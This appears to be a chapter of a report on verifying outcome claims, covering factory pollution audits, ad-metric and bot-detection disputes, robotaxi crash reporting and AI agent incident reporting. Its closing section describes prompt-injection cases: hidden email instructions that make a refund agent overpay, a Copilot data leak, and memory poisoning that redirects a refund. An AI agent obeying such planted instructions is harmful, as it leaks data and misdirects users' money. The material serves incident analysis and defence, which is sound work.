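Every factory in the new system got the whole package, so the experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, central payment and re-checks. Pay for accuracy started a year later than the rest, which gives some indication of its effect. The pollution levels auditors reported fell during the first year, then jumped by about a quarter of a standard deviation when the new pay began, with no similar jump in the old system. But the researchers did not randomise the timing, so something else could have caused the jump.

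The evidence that re-checks helped by themselves is weaker. In the last season, an audit firm reported more accurately at factories in the old system if one of its clients had recently been re-checked.

Duflo and colleagues argue that each part of the reform depends on the others. Without re-checks, a well-paid auditor could keep the money and skip the measurements. A reputation for leniency would still bring in business if factories could choose their auditors rather than having them randomly assigned.

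### From smoke to software

The factories were easier to audit than AI agents would be. The law set a limit for each pollutant, and auditors and re-checkers measured it in the same way, whereas auditors of a support agent would first have to agree on what counts as a resolution. Gujarat's regulator could also order a factory to submit an audit and close it if it refused, while a vendor with a poor success rate can usually decline to be audited. Even with those powers, the regulator received no audit from about 30% of the factories in a typical year, some of which disputed that the rule applied to them.

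The researchers raised the money for the central pool themselves, so the experiment does not show whether factories would have agreed to fund one. It also lasted only two years, and the researchers warn that re-checkers might eventually collude with auditors.

Software audits are easier to repeat than factory audits. A stored conversation and its payment record stay the same, so two auditors can examine exactly the same case, whereas a factory's smoke has changed by the time a second engineer arrives.

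### Facebook's missing seconds

No regulator assigns auditors in online advertising. Facebook sells ad space and also reports how people respond to the ads, so advertisers long had to trust its figures.

In 2016 Facebook admitted that for two years it had overstated the average time people spent watching videos. It had defined this average as total viewing time divided by the number of people who played the video. But exchange4media's *Facebook apologizes for "overstated" video metric* (2016) explains that Facebook had divided by the number of "views", which it counted only after three seconds.

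Suppose 1,000 people play each of two videos. Some leave after one second and the rest watch for ten (the numbers are invented).

| | Video A | Video B |
|---|---|---|
| Leave after 1 second | 400 | 800 |
| Watch for 10 seconds | 600 | 200 |
| Total viewing time | 6,400 seconds | 2,800 seconds |
| Average as Facebook defined it | 6.4 seconds | 2.8 seconds |
| Average as Facebook calculated it | 10.7 seconds | 14 seconds |

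Video A's average is 67% too high and Video B's is 400% too high. Video B now looks better than Video A because more people left it immediately.

The size of the error depends only on the share of people who stay for at least three seconds. If 60% stay, the reported average is 1.67 times the true one (1 ÷ 0.6). Facebook told an ad-buying agency that it had probably overestimated viewing time by 60% to 80%, which implies that between 56% and 63% of people stayed that long. Meyer (2018), in *Facebook Admitted That It Was Inflating Video Metrics*, reported that advertisers suing the company put the overestimate at 150% to 900%, which would mean that only 10% to 40% stayed.

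The advertisers had obtained about 80,000 pages of internal records and alleged that Facebook had known of the problem since January 2015. Facebook denied trying to hide the error and said it told customers when it found the mistake. According to IBTimes UK's *Facebook overestimated average time users spent watching videos*, it also said the error had not affected billing. The error could still have affected where advertisers chose to spend their money.

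Facebook's published definition was sensible, but its calculation did not follow it, so only someone with access to the underlying data could have noticed the mismatch. Intercom's customers, by contrast, can learn from its published rules that silence counts as success. In early 2017 Facebook agreed to let the Media Rating Council (MRC), an industry body that accredits audience measurement, audit its figures. It also began showing advertisers analysis from outside measurement firms.

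### Who checks for bots?

Advertisers also pay verification firms such as DoubleVerify and Integral Ad Science (IAS) to check that people are seeing their ads, rather than bots (automated programs that visit web pages).

When someone opens a web page, advertisers' software bids for the ad space in a fraction of a second. DoubleVerify offers a "pre-bid" filter that tries to stop the advertiser from bidding if the visitor is a bot. After an ad has appeared, DoubleVerify checks again for bots that got through. It removes ads shown to ordinary bots from the number the advertiser pays for, and flags those shown to malicious bots so that the advertiser can ask for a refund.

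Having the buyer pay for the check improves on Gujarat's old system, but it doesn't remove every conflict. DoubleVerify and IAS also sell services to publishers, who earn money from the ads. DoubleVerify also sells the filter and counts what the filter missed, much as an AI vendor counts its own agent's failures.

The MRC accredits DoubleVerify, but the MRC's standard requires only a check for bots after the ad has appeared. A firm can therefore meet the standard even if its pre-bid filter lets many bots through, as long as it takes them off the bill. Accreditation under that requirement doesn't show advertisers who pay extra for the filter how well it works.

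In March 2025, Adalytics' *On pre-bid bot detection and filtration* reported that ads from thousands of brands had gone to bots for years. Adalytics, which sells advertisers its own analysis of where their ads appear, obtained records from three bots that visit web pages for purposes such as research and security. Every ad in these records had therefore gone to a bot, and code in the ads indicated which companies had handled them. An IAS tool labelled as human 17% of visits by bots that openly identify themselves as bots. Adalytics also said that, based on their logs and invoices, clients appeared to have paid for ads shown to such bots.

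DoubleVerify (2025) replied ten days later that advertisers do not pay for these ads, because it removes them after they appear. It said it had reviewed all 115 of the report's examples and found no sign of its own measurement in 62. In the rest, it said it had detected every bot for which it still had full data. It added that over 90% of the examples came from URLScan, a security scanner that does not declare itself a bot by default, although Adalytics had called its study the largest analysis of declared bots.

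The last point seriously weakens the charge that DoubleVerify missed easy cases. Industry sources had told AdExchanger, a trade publication, that these bots were among the easiest to spot because they don't try to hide, but that description doesn't fit URLScan. DoubleVerify's reply does not explain the labels that IAS's tool produced, however, and DoubleVerify's claim about billing rests on its own records, which Adalytics cannot check. Adalytics also would not name the company behind one of its three bots.

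The two companies also used different denominators. DoubleVerify says its filter misses ordinary bots in less than 0.3% of all ads shown. For an advertiser who buys 100 million ads, that could still mean almost 300,000 shown to bots. Adalytics looked only at visits by bots, so it could find many of these failures but could not tell what share of advertisers' money they wasted. It warned readers not to draw conclusions about the scale of the problem. An outsider could settle the billing question by taking a random sample of ads shown to known bots and checking whether each one appears on an invoice.

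DoubleVerify's figures for its own filter also vary. In its reply, it said that filtering reduced ads shown to self-declared bots by 75% to 98%, depending on the customer's settings. In its later lawsuit against Adalytics, it put the reduction for ordinary bots at 99%. The two claims may cover different bots or settings, but a 75% reduction leaves 25 times as many ads shown to bots as a 99% reduction does.

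DoubleVerify sued Adalytics in May 2025, and in April 2026 a federal judge let its claims of defamation and false advertising go ahead, according to MediaPost's *DoubleVerify Can Proceed With Suit Against Adalytics, Judge Rules*. At this stage the judge had to assume that DoubleVerify's allegations were true, so he did not decide whether the report was false. He noted that the report read more like an analysis than an advertisement, but he allowed the advertising claim because DoubleVerify alleged that Adalytics publishes such reports to win customers. Adalytics calls the case an attempt by a large corporation to shut down criticism, according to MediaPost's *Adalytics Asks Judge To Toss DoubleVerify Suit*.

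Adalytics had included a disclaimer that an ad company was not necessarily at fault if an ad reached a bot. According to a law blog's summary of the ruling, *despite some skepticism, court mostly allows adtech vendor’s disparagement claims against competitor* (2026), the disclaimer was insufficient because it did not reject the specific implication that DoubleVerify objected to. Even a carefully hedged report on a rival's product can therefore lead to an expensive lawsuit.

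### Choosing and paying auditors of AI agents

Proposals for auditing AI often call for a "third party", but a third party may not be independent of the vendor. *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems* (Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues, 2026) defines it as someone outside the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. An employee from another department would qualify, as would a firm that the vendor hires, which is the arrangement that failed in Gujarat. Pieces would probably also hire the auditor that its settlement with Texas lets it use.

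Kim and colleagues distinguish an audit, which usually checks results after a system is in use, from "assurance", which also examines how people build and run it. Their assessors interview everyone from managers to the people the system affects, compare the answers and documents with a list of good practices, and recommend improvements. The researchers tried this on a document-tagging tool at a large company and a tool for allocating housing assistance at a public agency.

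This method would help a shop find out why its agent fails, but an agent can fail even if its makers followed good procedures. It also asks assessors to give advice, so on a second visit they may have to judge whether their own advice worked. American law limits the other services that financial auditors can sell to the companies they audit.

*The Watchtower Imperative* (Williams and Scurrell, 2026) takes a stricter position, that evaluators should be financially independent of the companies that deploy AI. It also recommends accreditation, rotation of evaluators and protection for whistleblowers. The paper is mainly about AI that harms people at vulnerable stages of life, but the same rules could apply to auditors of success rates. Auditors in Gujarat's old system still filed false reports despite accreditation and rotation. Financial independence therefore looks like the more important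 safeguard, although the proposal does not say who would pay evaluators instead.

Vendors could pay into a central pool like Gujarat's in proportion to the resolutions they bill, and a body representing their customers could assign accredited auditors at random. Suppose 100 shops each pay a vendor $9,900 a month, and auditing 400 conversations costs $1,000. Auditing every shop separately would cost about 10% of their bills. A single audit of 400 conversations drawn from all the shops would cost about 0.1%, and would measure the vendor's overall success rate as precisely as the separate audits measure each shop's. But it would include only about four conversations from each shop, too few to estimate that shop's own rate.

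Vendors have little reason to join such a scheme unless large customers require it in their contracts. A shop could also hire its own auditor, so that the vendor doesn't choose one, but the manager who bought the agent might still prefer an auditor who finds nothing wrong.

### Is disclosure enough?

A cheaper approach is to let interested parties do the measuring and have them disclose their interest. In *IB²*, Stenstrom, Vasantharajan and Sathianathan (2026) take this approach about as far as it can go. They compared eleven AI systems while employed by Iterate.ai, a competing vendor, and they write that their conflict of interest "cannot be mitigated by design". They had developed the tasks using Iterate.ai's systems, so leaving those systems out of the ranking does not make the tasks neutral. They also disclose that they keep the 128 tasks secret and gave the other vendors no chance to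 reply before publication.

Their disclosures include results under scoring rules they rejected, so a reader who disagrees with their rule can see how much it matters. Leaving failed responses out of the denominator, for example, moves GPT-5.6 Luna into first place. But nobody outside the company can check whether the secret tasks favour one product, and a reader who knows about the conflict still can't tell how many points to add or subtract. The evaluators accept this criticism and have published their procedure so others can apply it to different tasks.

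In Gujarat, everyone knew that factories paid their auditors. The reports were still inaccurate, and because the regulator knew about the payments, it treated its review of the reports as a formality. Disclosing who pays an auditor mainly helps people who can get a more accurate figure from another source.

### Access to records and the right to publish

The vendor's conversations and the shop's payment records contain names, addresses and sometimes details that shoppers would not want an auditor to read. Sharing a random sample exposes far fewer people than sharing the whole log. The shop could also match the two sets of records itself and remove the names before the auditor sees them. But the auditor would then have to trust the shop's matching, so someone should check a few cases against the originals.

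The records also contain commercial secrets, such as how many refunds a shop pays and how its agent decides when to refuse one. An auditor can usually leave these out and still publish the success rate, the definition of success and the sample size. The parties should agree on what to leave out before anyone knows the result. METR's work at Anthropic showed how little of the evidence may reach the public when a company can remove any confidential information.

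If a vendor's contract restricts benchmarking, a buyer could ask the vendor to waive that restriction for accredited auditors.

A right of reply would protect vendors without giving them control over the audit. DoubleVerify alleges that Adalytics sent a draft to news outlets but never asked DoubleVerify for comment. If Adalytics had asked, DoubleVerify could have pointed out before publication that URLScan does not identify itself. New York's Comptroller printed objections from the police and SoundThinking with the audit, so readers could judge both sides.

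### Checking the auditor, and the cost of an outsider

Gujarat's re-checks would be fairly easy to copy. A second auditor could re-read a random 80 of the 400 conversations, adding about $200 to the $1,000 audit. The second auditor should not compete for the same work. In Gujarat, the colleges that did the re-checks were not eligible to audit those factories.

Two auditors can agree and both be wrong, especially if neither has the shop's telephone records. The scheme's organisers could guard against this by adding test cases with known outcomes to the sample. Duflo and colleagues mention a similar idea from economic theory, in which an employer secretly changes something and checks whether the inspector reports it. An auditor who might meet such a case has a reason to examine every case properly.

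All this costs more than accepting the vendor's word. The researchers in Gujarat tentatively estimated that the new system cost about $1,300 per factory, including the factories' spending on pollution control, and brought benefits of about $7,300. Much of the benefit came from cleaner air and water for people living near the factories. A more accurate success rate would mostly benefit the vendor's customers, so it may be worth much less unless the agent's mistakes can seriously harm someone.

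An outsider also knows less about the product. DoubleVerify says that Adalytics mistook another company's code for DoubleVerify's, which one of its own engineers would have been unlikely to do. An auditor new to a support agent could count a test conversation as a real one, or overlook a refund that the shop paid as store credit. For complicated work such as financial auditing, Duflo and colleagues suggest assigning an auditor to the same company for more than a year. A longer assignment helps the auditor learn the product, but the auditor may also grow close to the people who make it.

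## Robotaxis: crash reports required by regulators

Companies that run driverless taxis on American roads have to report their crashes to the government, whereas a vendor of support agents can refuse an audit. Robotaxis therefore have the fullest public record of outcomes of any automated system covered so far. Waymo, owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, develops the driving software and runs the taxi service, so it is both vendor and customer. The end users are its passengers, but a crash can also hurt people who never chose to use the service.

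### What companies must report

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal regulator, first ordered companies to report these crashes in 2021. NHTSA issued the current version, *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), in April 2025. It took effect that June and runs until April 2028. The order applies only to companies that NHTSA names. It covers automated driving systems, which do all the driving under at least some conditions, and "Level 2" systems, which steer, brake and accelerate but require a person to watch the road throughout.

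Companies must report a crash if the system was on at any time in the 30 seconds before it and one of these things happened:

| Result of the crash | Automated driving system | Level 2 system |
|---|---|---|
| Death, hospital treatment, an airbag going off, or a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist struck | Within 5 days | Within 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away | Within 5 days | No report |
| Damage likely to exceed $1,000 | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
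| Less damage, but the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | By the 15th of the next month | No report |
| Less damage, and another vehicle hit the automated car | No report | No report |

The 2025 amendment introduced the $1,000 threshold. If a van scrapes a waiting robotaxi and does $600 of damage, the operator no longer has to report it, but it must report the same damage if the robotaxi scrapes the van. A fall in reported crashes after June 2025 could therefore come from the new rule instead of better driving.

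A company must report an alleged crash even before it has verified what happened, including one it learns about from a newspaper or a lawsuit. Fines can reach $27,874 per violation per day. The company may ask NHTSA to keep three items confidential: the software version, whether the car was in conditions it was designed for, and the written description of the crash.

In *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), a notice from May, NHTSA decided to keep the order as it was. It rejected suggestions that companies report their mileage and near misses, or that someone verify the reports. NHTSA argued that verification would delay the reports, and that it already looks for unreported crashes in police reports, news stories and complaints. It also plans to turn the order into a regulation.

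### California's disengagement reports

California's Department of Motor Vehicles collected a different measure from companies that tested self-driving cars on the state's public roads. The companies reported how many miles their cars had driven and how many "disengagements" had occurred, meaning times when the software stopped driving or the test driver took over. Newspapers and investors could then rank the companies by miles driven per disengagement.

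But each company tells its own test drivers when to take over. Suppose two companies test identical cars on identical streets for 100,000 miles each. The first tells its drivers to take over whenever they feel uneasy, and they do so 100 times. The second tells them to wait until a collision looks likely, and they take over 20 times. The second company looks five times as good, although its testing is more dangerous.

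Companies also test on different routes. A company could lower its rate by testing on quiet suburban roads, or by trying difficult manoeuvres in another state, since the reports covered only public roads in California. Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that the department describes the reports as records of each company's activity, not as comparisons between companies. California has since adopted rules that require more safety information, which makes it harder to compare one period with another.

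### Waymo's comparison with human drivers

Crashes are a better measure than disengagements because the operator cannot decide whether an airbag goes off. Waymo divides the number of crashes it has reported to NHTSA by its own mileage figures and compares the rate with that of human drivers. By the end of June 2026, its cars had driven 271.3 million miles with no human driver in Phoenix, Los Angeles, Austin, Atlanta and the San Francisco Bay Area. Waymo calculates that they had 82% fewer crashes with an injury than average human drivers would have had over the same distance, and 95% fewer with a serious injury or death.

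The size of the reduction depends on the type of crash:

| Crashes with any injury | Expected from human drivers | Waymo |
|---|---|---|
| Vehicles colliding at an intersection | 404 | 15 |
| One vehicle running into the back of another | 169 | 88 |
| Pedestrian hit | 93 | 7 |
| Only one vehicle involved | 72 | 2 |
| Cyclist hit | 65 | 9 |
| Motorcyclist hit | 43 | 8 |

Front-to-rear collisions make up almost half of Waymo's injury crashes. The comparison does not account for fault, so a crash in which another driver rear-ends a robotaxi adds as much to Waymo's rate as one in which a robotaxi runs into someone else.

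For the human benchmark, Waymo uses police records and traffic data from the counties where it operates. It leaves out freeways, where it has driven little, and gives more weight to the neighbourhoods where its cars drive most. It also raises the human injury rate, because NHTSA estimates that 32% of injury crashes are not reported to police. The adjustment is reasonable, since Waymo has to report every alleged injury, but the national estimate may not be accurate for these cities. Without it, the human rate would be about 2.6 injury crashes per million miles instead of 3.77, and Waymo's rate of 0.67 would be 74% lower than the human rate instead of 82%.

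The 95% figure is based on very few serious crashes. Waymo had about three, and human drivers would have had about 58 over the same distance. Waymo takes the severity of each crash from the police report and records it as "unknown" if it cannot get the report in time. If three more cases proved serious, the reduction would still be about 90%. Waymo says it has not driven far enough to draw conclusions about deaths alone.

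The average for human drivers includes people who are drunk, tired or looking at their phones. A city can therefore use the comparison to see what happens when robotaxis replace typical driving, but not whether they are safer than a careful, sober driver. Waymo says it lacks the mileage data to compare its crash rates with those of such drivers.

Waymo does all of the analysis itself, using methods its researchers have published in peer-reviewed journals. In an earlier paper, Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues found 85% fewer injury crashes over 7.14 million miles. The result has barely changed now that the analysis covers 38 times the distance. Waymo also publishes the identification number of each crash it counts, so anyone can look up the original report and redo the calculation. Outsiders still have to accept Waymo's mileage figures, because NHTSA does not collect mileage data.

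An outside study by the Insurance Institute for Highway Safety, a research group that insurers fund, also found that Waymo crashed less often than human drivers. It covered about 50 million miles and found 1.28 crashes per million miles for Waymo and 4.06 for human drivers, according to TechSpot's *Waymo robotaxis crashed 68% less often than human drivers* (2026). This 68% reduction is smaller than Waymo's 82%, but the institute presumably counted milder crashes too, because Waymo's rate in this study is almost twice its injury rate.

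Results for individual cities agree less well. Carscoops' *Waymo Crashes 68% Less Than Humans, Then You Reach Austin* (2026) presents Austin as an exception to the institute's finding, whereas Waymo reports 84% fewer injury crashes there, slightly better than its average. Archer (2026), in *Robotaxis in Phoenix have the lowest crash rate among major US cities*, describes a study in which robotaxis had their biggest advantage over human drivers in Phoenix. Waymo's injury-crash figures show the biggest advantage in San Francisco (90%) and a below-average one in Phoenix (71%). The claim that Waymo's cars crash less than human drivers is well supported, but the ranking of cities depends on which crashes and benchmark researchers choose.

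### Insurance claims as an outcome

Swiss Re, a company that insures other insurers, has worked with Waymo to compare liability claims, which people make when they want a driver or operator to pay for damage or an injury. Waymo summarises two studies. The first covered 3.8 million miles and found 76% fewer claims for property damage than for human drivers, and no injury claims at all. The second covered 25 million miles:

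| Waymo compared with | Property damage claims | Injury claims |
|---|---|---|
| All human-driven vehicles | 88% fewer | 92% fewer |
| Vehicles from model years 2018 to 2021 | 86% fewer | 90% fewer |

Newer cars have better safety equipment, so the second row is a fairer comparison for Waymo's fleet, but using it changes the result little. Waymo says this study is still under peer review.

An operator has less influence over claims than over events it labels itself. The person whose car was damaged decides whether to claim, and the operator cannot prevent a claim by calling the collision minor. The operator's record does look better when people don't claim, just as Intercom's does when it treats a customer's silence as a resolution. But unclaimed damage improves human drivers' records in the same way, and someone facing a repair bill has a much stronger reason to come forward than a shopper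 who got a poor answer.

Claims also reflect, at least roughly, who was responsible for a crash. A driver who rear-ends a stationary robotaxi will seldom have a good claim against Waymo, but the crash is included in Waymo's injury count if anyone was hurt.

The operator can still affect the number, for example by paying people before they make a formal claim or by using video from the car to defeat claims that a human driver would have had to settle. Waymo's summary contains no evidence that either happened. Claims can also take months or years to arrive, so a study that ends too soon will miss some of them.

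Waymo was closely involved in both studies. Three of the first study's six authors also worked on Kusano and colleagues' paper for Waymo. Swiss Re is not neutral either, since it may hope to sell insurance for robotaxis. But an insurer that underestimates claims will charge too little and lose money, so it has a better reason to estimate them accurately than a company whose only interest is advertising the result.

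### Tesla's safety figures

Tesla sells Full Self-Driving (FSD), a Level 2 system that a driver must supervise, and has also run robotaxis in Austin since June 2025. Its finance chief reportedly called a car using FSD "10x safer" than one driven by a person, and chief executive Elon Musk used a chart to claim 85% fewer crashes. In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal criticised these claims in a letter to NHTSA, published by the Office of Senator Markey (2026). Much of the letter relies on a Reuters investigation.

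According to the senators, Tesla counted crashes in which an airbag went off in its own cars, but compared them with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle was towed away. Many cars are towed after crashes too mild to set off an airbag. Suppose human drivers have ten tow-away crashes over some distance, four of them with airbags. A Tesla fleet that also has four airbag crashes over that distance is no safer, but Tesla's comparison would show 60% fewer crashes. Federal figures for airbag crashes were available.

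Tesla also counts a crash against FSD only if the system was on within five seconds of the impact, compared with 30 seconds in NHTSA's order. If FSD steers towards a barrier and the driver takes control eight seconds before hitting it, Tesla leaves the crash out. A driver who takes control 25 seconds before a crash may well have caused it alone, so NHTSA's window probably includes some crashes unrelated to the software.

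The senators also object that Tesla compares its fairly new cars with the much older average American car, but this may matter less. Adjusting for vehicle age changed Waymo's insurance claims result by only two percentage points. The senators wrote to argue for stricter reporting, but readers can check their main criticisms against the definitions.

Even if the definitions matched, FSD's crash rate would measure the combined performance of the software and an attentive driver, much as Presto's automation rate measured that of software and remote workers. It cannot be used to predict how the cars would perform without the driver.

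### The redacted crash descriptions

Until the spring of 2026, Tesla asked NHTSA to withhold the written descriptions of its robotaxi crashes. Fortune (2026) reported in February that Tesla had not responded when it asked about the company's record. EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) noted that Waymo and three other operators published detailed accounts.

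In its *Request for Confidential Treatment* (2026), a letter to NHTSA dated 9 March, Tesla argues that publishing material about eight crashes reported under the order would cause "substantial competitive harm" because it would reveal what its software can do, what data its cars record and send, and how it investigates incidents. Tesla does not say whether robotaxis were involved in the crashes. Its argument is a plausible reason to withhold technical files, but a less convincing one for withholding a sentence saying that a bus touched a parked car, especially when competitors publish such sentences.

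In May, Electrek reported that Tesla had refiled its older robotaxi reports and made the descriptions public. They cover 17 crashes between July 2025 and March 2026, all with an employee on board as a safety monitor. EVwire gives an average speed of 5.9 mph and reports that in several cases another vehicle had hit a stationary Tesla. Most of the descriptions therefore made Tesla look better than its critics had feared.

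Engadget's *New crash data highlights the slow progress of Tesla's robotaxis* reports that remote operators were driving during two of the crashes. In one, a safety monitor had asked for help, and the operator sped up, mounted the kerb and hit a metal fence. Without the description of this crash, a reader would have blamed the software for a human error, but would also have missed that the software had needed a human to take over.

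The senators complained in June that Tesla still regularly redacted details of crashes involving FSD. They asked why NHTSA's lawyers, who can reject requests for confidentiality, had not done so.

### One crash count, several rates

EVXL compared Tesla's robotaxi crashes in early 2026 with three figures for human drivers. Its ratios imply that the robotaxis crashed about once every 57,000 miles.

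| Human benchmark | Miles per crash | Robotaxi crash rate compared with humans |
|---|---|---|
| Including minor crashes that nobody reports | 200,000 | 3.5 times |
| Tesla's figure for minor collisions | 229,000 | 4 times |
| NHTSA figure | 500,000 | Nearly 9 times |

None of these ratios is reliable. Tesla has to report very light contacts, including some that a human driver would drive away from without reporting, so even the ratio in the first row may make Tesla look worse than it is.

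The mix of roads can mislead just as much. In an invented example, a company reports 24 crashes over 10 million miles:

| Road | Company's miles | Company's crashes | Company's crashes per million miles | Human crashes per million miles |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 6 million | 4 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| City streets | 4 million | 20 | 5.00 | 4.50 |
| All roads | 10 million | 24 | 2.40 | 3.33 |

In this example, the company's cars crash 11% more often than human drivers on both types of road. But on all roads combined, they appear to crash 28% less often, because they do only 40% of their driving on city streets, where crashes are more common, while people do 70% of theirs there. The company could advertise the combined figures in the bottom row without misstating any number.

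The same effect can make a company look worse. *Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), a critical blog post, reports that city streets rose from 36% to 42% of FSD miles in about a year. With the crash rates in the example, that change would raise the overall rate by 12% even if the cars drove as well as before. Motorhead acknowledges that city driving is harder, but a reader would need separate rates for each type of road to tell how much of any decline in safety is real.

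A company whose cars have driven few miles can easily have a good safety record. In July 2026, Tesla said that its robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles without supervision and with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Waymo's benchmark for human drivers in Austin is 3.25 injury crashes per million miles, or about 1.2 over that distance. If crashes happen at random, an average driver would have a chance of e^(−1.2), or roughly 30%, of having no injury crashes, and a 94% chance of having no serious-injury crashes. Whatever Tesla means by "notable", its result is compatible with its cars being very safe or only about as safe as an average driver.

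Four months later, *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* (Loynds, 2026) said that Tesla's new purpose-built taxi had been in eight crashes in the two months since its launch. That could be a terrible record or a good one, depending on whether the taxis had driven 100,000 miles or 10 million. Tesla knows the mileage but does not have to include it in its crash reports.

### Finding failures and ranking companies

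Lin and colleagues argue that people often misuse data like these because a number collected for one purpose looks suitable for another. A single crash report, such as one about a car that failed to see a cyclist, can alert NHTSA to a possible defect even if nobody knows how many miles the fleet has driven. Ranking two companies, however, requires the same definition of a crash for both, the miles each drove, similar roads and weather, and some confidence that both learned of a similar share of their crashes.

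NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a carmaker whose vehicles automatically send it data may report more crashes than one that relies on owners' complaints. This matters most for Level 2 systems in private cars. A ranking by number of reports could put the company with the best monitoring last, which would reward carmakers for monitoring their vehicles less.

NHTSA acknowledges these limits. It calls the order an "early-warning mechanism" and says the programme was not designed for comparison scorecards. Level 2 reports have served the order's purpose by contributing to numerous investigations. The senators reply that companies advertise their safety anyway, and that the regulator lacks the data to check their claims. They want NHTSA to collect mileage, fleet size and road type, along with the methods behind any safety claim a company makes publicly. Operators of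 driverless taxis already record their mileage, so reporting a monthly total would take little work. Matching it to road types and driving conditions would take more.

Crash reports also miss failures that involve no collision. In July 2026 the head of NHTSA told self-driving car companies to deal quickly with a "clear pattern" of interference with emergency vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles, NHTSA Says* (2026). A robotaxi that blocks an ambulance without a collision need not appear in a crash report or in Waymo's comparison, and might never lead to an insurance claim. Six weeks before the July statement, NHTSA had rejected wider reporting of incidents without a collision because of the burden on companies.

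Lin and colleagues propose an "evaluation contract", in which evaluators write down what they want to claim before they choose the data, then state the outcome, the denominator, the conditions and who controlled the evidence. They have not tested it. They accept that the operator must often take part, because it holds the mileage and sensor records, and they recommend open methods and independent replication to offset its interest in the result. Waymo's crash comparison meets much of this standard. Tesla's figures for FSD, as the senators describe them, do not meet the first requirement, because they count two different kinds of crash.

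NHTSA may eventually collect data closer to a performance measure. The Office of Management and Budget lists a planned NHTSA rule on assessing automated driving, which would include repeatable tests and metrics for tracking safety outcomes. NHTSA would first ask the public how to do this.

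## Incident reporting for AI agents: proposals and early laws

An incident report describes one event in which an AI system caused harm or nearly did, so that others can find the cause and prevent a repeat. The US road-safety regulator uses crash reports in this way, and most proposals for tracking failures of AI agents follow its example. *EU AI Act unpacked #30* (2025), a summary by the law firm Freshfields, lists early warning, accountability, prompt correction and transparency as the European Commission's reasons for requiring such reports. None of these purposes requires counting the tasks that went well, so the reports cannot give a success rate.

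### Forty reports or ten?

Suppose product A has 40 incident reports from 10 million tasks and product B has 10 from 100,000. A buyer who saw only the report totals would choose B, even though its rate of 100 reports per million tasks is 25 times A's rate of 4.

Even this comparison is misleading if one product's users report a larger share of failures. For example, nurses using B in hospitals might report one failure in 20, while online shoppers using A report one in 1,000.

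| | Product A | Product B |
|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | 40 | 10 |
| Tasks | 10,000,000 | 100,000 |
| Reports per million tasks | 4 | 100 |
| Share of failures that users report | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 20 |
| Actual failures | 40,000 | 200 |
| Failure rate | 0.4% | 0.2% |

B fails half as often as A. B is the better product whenever its users are more than 25 times as likely as A's users to report a failure, but nobody can determine whether that is true using only the reports and task counts.

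The number of reports also depends on what counts as one incident. If a faulty update makes product A pay 3,000 shoppers twice, its vendor could record one incident or 3,000, a rate of either 0.1 or 300 per million tasks. In *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026) list this among the unsettled questions, along with whether near misses should count and what a first report should contain. They also ask who should watch for incidents when the signs are scattered across several companies.

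### Reconstructing a failure

Someone fixing an agent needs to know how it failed more than how often it fails. In *Incident Analysis for AI Agents*, Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan (2025) borrow a method from aviation, where investigators trace an accident back from the crew's mistake to poor supervision and management decisions.

Ezell and colleagues sort the possible causes of an AI agent incident into system factors, contextual factors and cognitive errors. Suppose a refund agent sends a shopper $400 instead of $40. System factors concern how the developer built the agent, including its training data, its standing instructions and the software around the model. Contextual factors are the conditions the agent met while handling the refund. The shop's order database might have been down, or the shopper's email might have contained hidden instructions to the agent, an attack known as prompt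 injection. Cognitive errors include overlooking or misreading the price, choosing the wrong remedy and filling in the payment form incorrectly. The researchers use this term without assuming that agents think as people do.

Several of these explanations can be true at once. If hidden instructions caused the overpayment, the developer could have filtered them out and the shop could have limited how much the agent could pay. A vendor that leaves "customer-caused" failures out of its success rate therefore often leaves out failures it could also have prevented.

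To choose between explanations of an incident, investigators need the agent's full activity log, a record of changes to the system, and details of the tools it used. Ezell and colleagues want the incident report to name the exact model and system version, describe the tools, and include the log with sensitive information removed. The developer would keep the rest for investigators, including the model's written reasoning and the state of each tool before and after the agent used it, such as the contents of a shopping cart. Investigators can't fully rely on the written reasoning, because it does not always match how the model reached its answer.

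The researchers show how little outsiders can learn without this material. In 2025 a security firm found that a malicious email containing hidden commands could make Microsoft 365 Copilot reveal confidential data without the user doing anything. Microsoft fixed the flaw, but nobody can tell from the public notices whether Copilot mistook the commands for the user's or recognised that they came from someone else and obeyed anyway.

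Companies may also delete logs before anyone asks for them. When Ezell and colleagues wrote, Anthropic kept inputs and outputs for 30 days by default, or up to two years if it detected a breach of its usage policies. Anthropic and OpenAI both offered to store nothing for approved customers. If a shopper notices a missing refund on a card statement five weeks after a conversation with an agent, the log of that conversation may already be gone. Ezell and colleagues suggest keeping logs longer when an agent does riskier work, such as making purchases from a user's account.

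Some failures take even longer to appear. In March, an attacker might use an email to plant a false bank account number in the memory of a shop's agent. This would do no harm until October, when the agent sends a refund to that account in a conversation that looks normal. Pustozerova, Bagdasarian and colleagues (2026) therefore propose in *Beyond Predictable Paths* that a security incident be described as a trajectory, meaning the whole sequence of steps that led to it. Their list of what to include, based on the views of 23 experts, covers everything the agent read from or wrote to its memory, each tool call and its response, messages between agents, and the chain of people or agents that passed on the task.

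They also separate what an agent could do from what it did. A vendor may design an agent to issue refunds on its own while a person approves each one in practice, so the report should record both intended and actual autonomy. This entry would also help anyone checking an automation rate. In Presto's case, it would have shown that a remote worker had entered the order.

Pustozerova and colleagues have not tried their scheme on real incidents, and they acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to store so much detail efficiently. Attackers may also alter the logs, so vendors would have to use tamper-resistant storage.

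### Pooling users' reports

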